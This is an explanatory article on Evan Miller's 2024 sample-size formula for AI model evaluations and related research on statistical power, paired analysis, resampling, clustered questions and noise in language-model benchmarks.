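# Evan Miller on statistical power and sample size in AI model evaluations

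## Statistical power and AI evals before November 2024

Evan Miller works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and has written about the statistics of experiments since at least 2010. In November 2024 Miller published *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper on how to analyse evals, the fixed sets of questions or tasks on which developers score AI models (public ones are usually called benchmarks). Its fifth section, on planning, gives a formula for how many questions an eval needs to show whether one model beats another by a given margin, such as three percentage points. The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest difference that an existing eval can reliably detect, which helps a user decide whether the eval is worth running. Both calculations depend on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size.

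### Standard error, significance and power

If a model answers 330 of 500 questions correctly, it scores 66%, but people usually want to know how well it answers questions of that kind in general. Miller therefore treats the questions as a random draw from a super-population, an imagined and unlimited pool of possible questions, and the score as an estimate of the average over that pool. The random draw is an idealisation. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even for part of their items.

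A different draw of 500 questions would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between a measured average and the true one. When every answer is either right or wrong, it equals √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 66% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points. Such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so the score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 70%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

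Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, consider two models that take the same test of 500 questions. Model A would answer 64% of the whole pool of questions correctly and model B 66%. On any one question, there is a 6% chance that only B gets it right and a 4% chance that only A does. B finishes 10 questions ahead on average, but the lead varies from one draw of questions to another, with a standard error of about 7 questions, or 1.4 points. The variance per question is 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error is √(0.0996/500) = 0.0141. This is a paired analysis, which compares the models question by question. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 3.0 points, because it would ignore that both models are right or both are wrong on 90% of the questions.

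A significance test starts by assuming that A and B are equally good. If they were, the leads in repeated draws would form a bell curve around zero, and only 5% of them would lie more than 1.96 standard errors away, half on each side. An analyst who declares a difference whenever the lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction will therefore be wrong in 5% of the cases where no difference exists. This accepted error rate is the significance level, α. In the example, the threshold is a lead of about 14 questions.

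A type I error is declaring a difference that does not exist, and its probability is α. A type II error is missing a real difference, and its probability is β. Power is 1 − β. According to J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, α is usually set at 5% and power at 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the assumed size.

Model B really is better than A in the example, so its leads across draws form a bell curve centred on 10 questions. A lead must still reach 14 questions to be significant, so the test detects B's advantage in only about 29% of draws. Even if B's true advantage were 14 questions, or 1.96 standard errors, half of all draws would fall short. For 80% power, only the lowest fifth of the curve may fall below the threshold. The lowest fifth of a bell curve ends 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the true gap must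 be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which in this example is 20 questions, or 4 points.

Those 4 points are the minimum detectable effect (δ) of this eval for these two models, which is the smallest true difference that an eval of a given size detects with the chosen power. The threshold of 2.80 standard errors applies to the true gap and is used to plan the eval. Once the results are in, an analyst compares the observed gap with 1.96 standard errors. An observed lead of 16 questions is therefore significant even though the minimum detectable effect is 20 questions. An observed lead of 8 is not significant, but it does not show that the models are equal, since this eval misses a true 2-point advantage about seven times in ten.

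### Fixing the sample size in advance

Miller came to these calculations through website experiments, and formerly worked as a statistics engineer at Eppo, which sells software for running such experiments. In an A/B test, a site shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the conversion rates, the share of each group that buys something or signs up. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, April 2010) criticized the common practice of watching the results as they arrived and stopping once the software reported a significant difference.

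The usual significance calculation assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of observations beforehand. Miller imagines an experiment that someone checks after 200 visitors and again after 500, with no real difference between the pages. In some runs the result will be significant by luck at 200 but not at 500, so an experimenter who stops at the first significant result will report a false positive that waiting until the end would have avoided. Each extra check makes a false positive more likely. In the worst case, when the experimenter tests after every visitor, up to 150 visitors, with a conversion rate of 50%, the false positive rate rises from the nominal 5% to 26.1%.

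The remedy is to choose the sample size first and wait until the experiment reaches it before acting on the results. Miller's rule of thumb is n = 16σ²/δ², where n is the number of visitors in each group, δ is the smallest effect the experimenter wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a conversion rate p. The difference between the groups has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and setting δ equal to the threshold of 2.80 standard errors gives n = 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds to the rule's 16. At a conversion rate of 50%, detecting a change of 2 points takes 10,000 visitors per version. The two models in the earlier example also differ by 2 points, but detecting that difference would take only about 2,000 questions because both models answer the same questions and mostly agree.

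The article's reading list includes *So you want to run an experiment, now what?* (2010), in which List, Sadoff and Wagner collected such rules for economists. They noticed that most economic experiments put at least 30 subjects in each group regardless of the design, and they asked experimenters to base sample sizes on the significance level, the power and the minimum detectable effect instead. Miller's 2024 derivation for evals follows the same paper.

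Readers kept asking what the equations in the 2010 article meant, so Miller (2013) released an online *Sample Size Calculator*, announced in *Announcing Evan's Awesome A/B Tools*. Users enter the current conversion rate and the smallest difference worth detecting, then set power and significance with sliders. The calculator gives the number of subjects needed for each version.

A website can collect a larger sample by waiting for more visitors, but the user of a public benchmark normally has to accept a fixed number of questions and calculate the minimum detectable effect from it. J-PAL likewise recommends that when a budget or a partner's circumstances fix the sample, researchers work out what the study could detect before deciding whether to go ahead. Miller had already asked the makers of A/B-testing software to display the minimum detectable effect during an experiment instead of the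 running significance level.

### Power in language benchmarks, 2020

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had paid little attention to power when Card and colleagues took up the subject in 2020, estimating it by simulation. The researcher assumes a true gap between two models and a rate at which they agree, simulates their results on a test of n questions, and runs the significance test planned for the real data. For accuracy scores this is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the models disagree. After thousands of repetitions, the power is the share of runs that yield a significant result in the right direction. For the 500-question example, simulation gives a power of about 25%, a little under the 29% from the bell curve. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80%. Simulation also works for scores that have no simple formula for power. For BLEU, a standard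 measure of machine translation, Card and colleagues found that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one point.

They then examined GLUE, at the time a leading collection of language-understanding tasks. From 14 papers they gathered 119 accuracy comparisons and 57 claims of improvement, which they used to estimate how much a new model typically gains over the previous best. They used the predictions of ten strong models to estimate how often such models agree. From these two estimates they calculated each task's minimum detectable effect at 80% power and compared it with the average gain that papers had claimed. The table shows six of the tasks, including WNLI (what a pronoun refers to), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and SST-2 (whether a film review is favourable).

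| Task | Test questions | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. WNLI is tiny, but MRPC and SST-2 each have more than 1,700 questions. Gains on those two were hard to detect because the best models already scored 92% and 97%, respectively, and the remaining gains had shrunk to about 0.6 of a percentage point. Card and colleagues suggested that the field consider retiring both as a basis for comparing models. They also expected the gap between claimed and detectable gains to grow, because the claimed gains in the table came from comparisons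 with weaker baselines than the current best model.

Most of the surveyed papers had not reported a significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues had to infer the power of past comparisons. For each reported improvement, they predicted the expected gain and the agreement rate from all the other comparisons. They estimated that only 46% of the improvements had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. These estimates are rough because the regression used to predict the gains explained 69% of their variation, and nobody reran the tests on the models' actual answers.

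Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. In the 500-question example, B's true lead is 10 questions but only a lead of at least 14 is significant, so any significant lead for B is partly luck and overstates the true one. Statisticians call this exaggeration type M error (M for magnitude), and in the simulation by Card and colleagues it averages a factor of 1.9. A typical significant result would show a gap of nearly 4 points when the real one is 2. With 2,000 questions the factor falls to 1.1. A small test can even produce a significant result in favour of the worse model. If researchers publish mainly their significant findings, the gaps reported in the literature will tend to be exaggerated.

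### The highest number in bold

Card and colleagues counted a paper as claiming an improvement if it printed a new model's score in bold and stated in the text that the model was the state of the art. Researchers continued to present results this way, and to omit significance tests, after Card and colleagues' paper appeared. Omitting the tests had been growing more common in machine translation. Marie and colleagues examined 769 papers from a ten-year span, and fewer than 30% of the recent ones tested for significance, according to *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022). Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

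The omission mattered most on small benchmarks. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting point, and computed confidence intervals for their scores throughout training. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, the 95% interval extended on average 0.7 points either side of the score. On COPA, which has 100 questions, it extended 8.3 points. They noted that major model releases and leaderboards rarely reported statistical significance. The methods had been in print for years, so ignorance of them is a poor explanation. *Position* (2026) puts more weight on incentives. It argues that pressure to publish rewards bold claims, and that conferences and journals do not penalise authors whose claims go beyond their evidence.

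In the 2024 paper, Miller says the prevailing attitude is "highest number is best", with the industry putting the top score in bold but not necessarily testing it for statistical significance. He notes exceptions, including Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that shows confidence intervals, and Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models. In an invented example, a model called Galleon beats another called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought wins by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, and by 2.7 on MGSM, which has 250 school-mathematics problems in each of several languages. Someone counting bold numbers would pick Dreadnought, which wins two of the three evals, both by wider margins than Galleon's. But the standard errors of the three differences are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points respectively, and only Galleon's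 lead on MATH is more than 1.96 times its standard error, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. On HumanEval, the true gap would have to be about 5.9 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

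## Miller's sample-size formula of November 2024

The figure of 5.9 points on HumanEval comes from a standard error that Miller supplied with the invented scores. Someone planning an eval has no scores yet, so they must predict the standard error. The formula does this by separating the randomness in which questions are selected from the randomness in a model's answers.

### Question variance and answer variance

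Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Miller therefore writes the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i. The question mean, x_i, is the average score the model would get if it answered question i repeatedly. The answer error, ε_i, is the score on one answer minus x_i. If a model solves a problem in 70% of attempts, x_i is 0.7, and a single attempt scores either 1 (an error of +0.3) or 0 (an error of −0.7). The variance of the error is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

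When models A and B answer the same questions, the question variance of the difference between them is

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B).

Var(x_A) measures how much A's question means vary across the super-population. The covariance is positive when the two models tend to do worse on the same questions, and subtracting it makes a paired analysis more precise. If A's success rate were exactly 3 points above B's on every question, ω² would be zero, and the gap would be the same for every selection of questions, apart from answer errors.

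The answer variance, σ², is the variance of ε_i averaged over all questions. Each model has its own, and because the two models' errors are independent, σ_A² and σ_B² add up. Resampling reduces them: if a model answers each question K times and the eval records the average, its answer variance falls to σ²/K. The standard error of the difference between the two models is therefore

SE = √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n).

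For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per question, the sum of the three variances equals the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, minus the square of the gap in their accuracy. The variance of 0.0996 in the 500-question example from Card and colleagues is this sum.

### The formula and its inputs

The derivation takes two lines. Let t be the smallest observed lead that counts as significant. If the models are really equal, t must lie z_α/2 standard errors above zero. If the true gap is δ, t must lie z_β standard errors below δ, so that only a fraction β of results fall short of it:

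z_α/2 = t/SE and z_β = (δ − t)/SE.

Adding the two equations removes t and leaves z_α/2 + z_β = δ/SE. Putting in the expression for SE and solving for n gives Miller's sample-size formula:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

At 5% significance and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more questions, while halving δ takes four times as many. Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable effect of an eval with n questions:

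δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n).

Researchers can use the first version to size a new eval, to find how small a random subsample of a large eval would be enough, and to help choose K. The second version is for evals with a fixed number of questions.

The analyst has to estimate the variances from earlier results in which models answered each question K times, where Miller specifies that K should be much larger than 1. For each model and question, the analyst averages the K scores to estimate x_i. The variance of the differences between the two models' averages estimates ω², and the variance of the individual scores around their own average, with a divisor of K − 1, estimates σ². When K is small, random error in the averages inflates the estimate of ω² by (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K unless the analyst subtracts that amount. The estimates also depend on which two models are compared.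 Two versions of one model will probably agree on which questions are hard more than two unrelated models do, in which case comparing them will take fewer questions.

### The advice of at least 1,000 questions

In the paper's worked example, Miller calculates how many questions an eval needs to detect a gap of 3 points with 80% power at the 5% level. He sets ω² to 1/9 and both answer variances to zero, which gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969 questions. He calls the inputs fictional but reasonable, and concludes that new evals should have "at least 1,000 questions in order to have good signaling ability".

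The value of 1/9 for ω² is an arithmetic slip and should be 1/12. It comes from an earlier illustration in which the question means of both models are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. An even spread has a variance of 1/12, so the two variances add up to 1/6, and the paper correctly gives the covariance as 1/24. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12. When both models have the same variance, pairing reduces the total by a fraction equal to the correlation, so 1/9 would require a correlation of 1/3. With the correct value, the example needs only 727 questions.

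The assumption of zero answer variance matters much more. It holds when the analyst can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, such as the right letter in a multiple-choice question. Miller recommends this method where it is possible, but it does not work when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, so the analyst then has to grade sampled answers. If question means are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a right-or-wrong answer has an average variance of 1/6, the value the paper uses in its next example. Adding 1/6 for each model raises the total variance from 1/12 to 5/12. With one answer per question, the eval then needs 3,634 questions to detect the same 3-point gap, or 3,876 with the paper's ω² of 1/9.

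The figure of 1,000 therefore assumes that answer variance has been eliminated. If it remains, an eval of 1,000 questions, each answered once, has a minimum detectable effect of 5.7 points under the same assumptions. Such an eval could still detect a 3-point gap between models that rarely disagree. For right-or-wrong scores, 1,000 questions are enough if the share that exactly one of the two models gets right is at most about 11.5%. In the example with evenly spread question means, that share is 42%.

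Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, merely to reduce the variance in its answers. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which removes this variance but can increase the variance between questions. Miller's example is a true/false eval in which the model's average scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, every question that the model used to get right more than half the time scores 1, and every other question scores 0. The variance of the question averages rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature (1/12 between questions plus 1/6 from randomness in the answers). The standard error of the model's score therefore stays the same, and resampling can no longer reduce it. Changing the temperature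 can also change the model's average score, so the eval would be measuring a somewhat different model.

### More questions or more answers

The paper's second example has 198 questions, keeps ω² at 1/9, and sets each model's answer variance to 1/6. According to Miller, increasing K from 1 to 10 for both models lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With ω² corrected to 1/12, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Miller does not name an eval in the example, but *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* confirms that 198 is the size of GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

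The improvement is large because pairing has already removed much of the question variance, leaving mostly answer variance. Resampling can remove at most two thirds of the variance in a single model's score in Miller's example, and up to four fifths of the variance in the difference between two models with a correlation of 0.5. Resampling doesn't reduce the question variance, so even with unlimited answers, a test of 198 questions could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 5.7 points. A test of 1,000 questions with a single answer each has the same limit.

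Collecting ten answers to each of 198 questions takes 1,980 answers per model. Spreading those answers over 1,980 different questions would lower the minimum detectable effect from 6.8 points to 4.1. New questions always have this advantage when the number of answers is fixed. If each model gives N answers in total, spread over N/K questions, the variance of the difference is (Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B²)/N, which is smallest at K = 1. Another answer to an old question averages out only the variation among answers to that question, while a new question also averages out the variation between questions. The table shows how many more answers resampling requires to detect a 3-point gap, using the corrected ω² and an answer variance of 1/6 per model.

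| Answers per question (K) | Questions needed | Total answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,634 | 3,634 |
| 2 | 2,181 | 4,362 |
| 4 | 1,454 | 5,816 |
| 10 | 1,018 | 10,180 |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It compares three ways of spending a fixed number of model calls when 200 questions are available and differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance. The first plan asks every question three times. The second runs a pilot on 30 questions to find out where the variance lies, adds the other 170 questions, and only then tries different wordings of the prompt. The first plan's error is 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the second's. The third plan asks each question once and stops improving when the questions run out.

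Resampling therefore makes most sense for a small public benchmark whose questions are all in use already. It can also suit a new eval if questions are expensive to write. If writing a question costs w and collecting one answer from each model costs c, the cheapest design has K = √((w/c) × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²). In the example above, the ratio of answer variance to question variance is 4, so if a question costs 25 times as much as a pair of answers, the best K is 10. But authors usually intend an eval for many comparisons, and each reuse lowers the writing cost per comparison, which favours writing more questions.

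The formula gives every question the same number of answers, but an analyst could repeat only some of the questions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a method for dividing a fixed number of outputs between different tasks and repeated runs of selected ones. They tested it on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. Their method gave narrower confidence intervals on average than choosing tasks uniformly at random for 15 of the 16, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. Random sampling would need about twice as many outputs to achieve the same reduction.

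### Related questions

The n in the formula counts independent questions, but many evals contain clusters of related ones. DROP and RACE-H, two reading comprehension tests, include several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same 250 problems in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information about the model than one question about each of ten passages.

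Miller handles this with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the average score, then adds the product of the two scores' deviations from the average for every pair of questions in the same cluster. If the scores within each cluster always rise and fall together, each cluster counts as a single observation. If they are unrelated, the added terms cancel out and the standard error does not change.

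The paper reports clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on these three evals. Because n is proportional to the variance, clustering multiplies the required sample size by the square of the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error. Dividing the number of questions by that square gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

| Eval | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
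|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. An author who follows the 1,000-question advice may therefore need several thousand questions if they are clustered. At DROP's ratio the multiplier is 9.3, so matching the precision of 1,000 independent questions would take 9,300 clustered ones, and most of the additional questions would need new passages.

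These ratios are for single models' scores. The ratio for the difference between two models can be lower, because if both models struggle with the same passages, subtracting one score from the other cancels some of the shared difficulty. For comparisons, Miller gives clustered versions of ω², σ_A² and σ_B² that fit into the same formula. Analysts who estimate them from a subsample should draw whole clusters, since single questions from many passages would not show the correlation within each passage.

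### Checking an existing eval

Miller's paper gives a rule for the size of new evals and a test that users can apply to old ones. Miller did not survey existing benchmarks, unlike Card and colleagues, who had examined GLUE. The paper's full comparison of two models is fictional, between Galleon and Dreadnought.

The calculation that gave a minimum detectable effect of 5.9 points on HumanEval gives 2.0 points on MATH and 4.8 on MGSM. Only the observed gap on MATH, 2.5 points, exceeds the minimum detectable effect for its eval. Detecting the observed 3.1-point gap on HumanEval with 80% power would take about 590 problems instead of 164. Detecting the 2.7-point gap on MGSM would take about 780 problems, each in ten languages.

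The MGSM result depends on the cluster adjustment. Without it, each model's score has a standard error of 0.9 points. An analyst who treated the 2,500 questions as independent would get a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference, even without pairing, and would conclude that Dreadnought's lead is significant. On MATH, a random subsample of about 2,100 of the 5,000 problems would be enough for a user who wants to detect only gaps of 3 points or more between these two models.

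## Small evals and measured noise, 2025 to early 2026

Miller's formula assumes that if the questions were redrawn many times, one model's measured leads over another would form a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) makes this approximately true for large samples, but many newer evals are small because their tasks are expensive to write or run. The formula also needs variances, and Miller's worked examples used invented ones. In 2025 and early 2026, researchers tested the bell-curve approximation on small evals and measured the variances of real ones.

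### The bell curve in small evals

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, discuss small evals such as AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. They simulated evals to test how often the usual 95% confidence interval contains a model's true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong answers to 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed answers, also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

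The interval fails most visibly near 0 and 100%, because the standard error depends on the observed score. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. Miller's sample-size formula can fail in the same way. If two models answer every question in a small pilot correctly, the estimated variances are zero and the formula gives a sample size of zero.

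For a single model's score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements, both of which stayed close to their stated coverage in small evals. The Wilson interval (1927) includes every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy instead of from the score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, then updates on the results. Its lower limit for the same score is also 84%.

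For clustered questions and for paired comparisons, they recommend Bayesian models fitted by simulation. In small samples, Miller's clustered standard errors and the usual method for paired differences both gave intervals that were too narrow. When the two models were equally good, however, the usual paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one. False positives can occur only in that case, so the objection has less force against a test of whether two models differ than against an interval for the size of the gap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that the Bayesian paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. A likely reason is that the method draws 10,000 random guesses at the models' accuracies and weights them by how well they fit the results, and fewer guesses fit as the data grow.

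Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts that the CLT works poorly below a few hundred questions, but replies that with 100 questions the errors matter only in the tails. The disagreement is more about emphasis than fact. At 100 questions, a CLT-based 95% interval misses the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Significance tests depend on the tails, so the error is worth correcting, especially since the Wilson interval takes one line of code in standard software.

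The corrections make a small eval's error bars more accurate, but they do not give the eval more power. The uniform prior in the Bayesian interval adds only as much information as two extra answers, one right and one wrong. Two models that both score 20 out of 20 could still differ by ten points in true accuracy. The objection also matters little when planning an eval to detect small gaps, because that usually takes many hundreds of questions anyway. When the formula gives fewer than a few hundred questions, or the budget allows no more than that, a planner can check the power by simulation, as Card and colleagues did.

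### Pooling results when tasks are expensive

Running an agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, can cost hundreds of dollars in computation per task. For such evals, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose hierarchical Bayesian models in *HiBayES* (2025). These estimate the results for all AI models, domains and tasks together. If an AI model has attempted only a few tasks in one domain, its results in related domains influence the estimate, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method even for evals with fewer than 20 data points.

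Unlike the Wilson interval, pooling can increase power because it uses information from other results, but it assumes that the pooled groups resemble one another. The advantage is smaller when data are plentiful. For example, when the UK AI Security Institute compared two models across several subject areas, pooling gave differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests. The 2026 conference paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, reports a larger benefit on an agent benchmark. Its estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters.

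The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made a similar case in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It analysed the results with mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On GPQA Diamond, this gave narrower intervals than averaging the scores. NIST notes that the method needs more assumptions about the data but also provides some ways to check them.

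### How large the variances are

Wang, a researcher at Meta, published the noise paper in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Its "all-pairs" method applies the paired analysis to every pair of models on an eval, using millions of scored answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Wang could separate question variance from answer variance only where models had answered each question several times.

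The total is surprisingly predictable. If model A has accuracy p and model B scores about the same, then with one answer per question

Var[A − B] ≈ p(1 − p).

This is also the variance of A's score, so the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Without pairing, it would be √2 times as large.

Wang derives the rule from a simplified case in which both models have the same success rate, u, on each question. These rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard. The question variance of the difference is then zero, and the answer variance, 2u(1 − u), averages exactly p(1 − p). Real models' success rates on each question match less closely, but the total variance still stays near the value the rule gives, which Wang's derivation does not fully explain.

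Putting the rule into Miller's formula gives n = 7.85 × p(1 − p)/δ² for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Accuracy of both models | Questions needed to detect 3 points | Gap detectable with 100 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,180 | 14.0 |
| 80% | 1,400 | 11.2 |
| 90% | 785 | 8.4 |

Miller's example with evenly spread success rates required 3,634 questions for models that average 50%, so real evals are less noisy than that. They are still much noisier than the example with no answer variance that led to the advice to use 1,000 questions. With one answer per question, 1,000 questions can detect a 3-point gap only if the models score above about 87% or below about 13%. At 90% accuracy, a 3-point gain removes nearly a third of the remaining errors, so a developer may care about smaller gaps and need more questions.

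The rule also shows how much comparisons have changed since 2020. In Card and colleagues' 500-question example, the models scored about 65% and the variance was 0.0996, but the rule gives a variance of 0.23. Classifiers at that time normally gave the same answer to a repeated question, so comparing them involved little or no answer variance.

Wang found exceptions to the rule. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that do little better than guessing agree less than the rule implies, so the variance is higher. The variance is lower for two coding systems that filtered the same output instead of each producing their own. All the data come from evals where answers are marked right or wrong, and the rule may not apply to other kinds of score.

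### Averaging out the answer variance

Answer variance usually exceeds question variance in Wang's paired comparisons. Wang had about 1,000 answers per model to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers, so the question variance was less than a quarter of the answer variance. If the ratio were exactly one to four, collecting ten answers per question would reduce the 2,180 questions needed at 50% accuracy to about 610.

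The balance between answer variance and question variance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question variance was larger at 0.2, but the total barely changed. This is consistent with Miller's argument against lowering the temperature to reduce variance.

For HumanEval, Wang estimates the effect of pairing and averaging when models score about 50%.

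| Analysis | Standard error of the difference (points) | Observed gap needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

These thresholds apply to observed gaps. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large, which is 11 points for a paired analysis of single answers and 3 to 6 points after averaging. So an analyst who used both pairing and averaging at this accuracy would get roughly the 2.1-point standard error that Miller invented for HumanEval.

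The gain can be larger when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, testing them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software. With one answer per task and a paired analysis, the gap was 1.7 times its standard error (a z-score of 1.7), which is not significant. Wang then averaged each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, and the z-score rose to 3.5. To get the same increase from single answers, Wang would have needed about 2,100 tasks. Averaging helped this much because the questions contributed about a sixth as much standard error as the answers did.

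Wang did not adjust for clusters of related questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured their effect on the scores of single models. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories, and 40 tasks from two of these gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set. The effect was far larger on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school-mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Someone planning an eval can often predict this loss of information from existing results. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions based on ten earlier submissions were within 3% for a typical other submission, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

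### When the average is the wrong measure

Averaging many answers estimates how often a single answer is right, but another measure may matter more depending on how people use the model. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of getting any true/false question right and model B has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, B's advantage becomes statistically significant. But if each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100%. Evaluators therefore have to decide separately whether a significant gap is large enough to matter.

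The average can favour the less useful model. Suppose model A solves each problem in 10% of attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. A's average is 10% and B's is 50%. If a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution, as in formal mathematics, A will solve every problem given enough attempts, while B will still solve only half. Wang still recommends averaging for most controlled experiments, such as tests of a new training method, where the expected effects are small.

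Some evaluators defend very small evals by arguing that their tasks are too hard to solve by guessing. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has fewer than 100 tasks. Wang accepts that solving an important open problem would be impressive even if it were the only task in the eval. But models would usually fail such a task, and a failure provides almost no information. If models solve the tasks fairly often, chance affects the scores much as it does on easier tests. Wang suggests that small, hard evals should record more than whether each attempt passed, such as how the model reached its solution.

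Solving one hard problem also shows what a model can do, but it is too little evidence that the model is better than a rival. Suppose one model solves five tasks that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails. If the models were equally good, all five tasks would favour the same model, whichever it was, about 6% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. At least six such tasks are needed for significance, however hard they are.

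### These tasks or the wider skill

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, calculate how many runs an evaluation needs, instead of how many tasks. They tested three coding models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran all 500 tasks ten times for every combination. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

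Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the software that runs the models can still change a word, and the attempts then diverge. The setting also changed some average scores. With one of the agent programs, the model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

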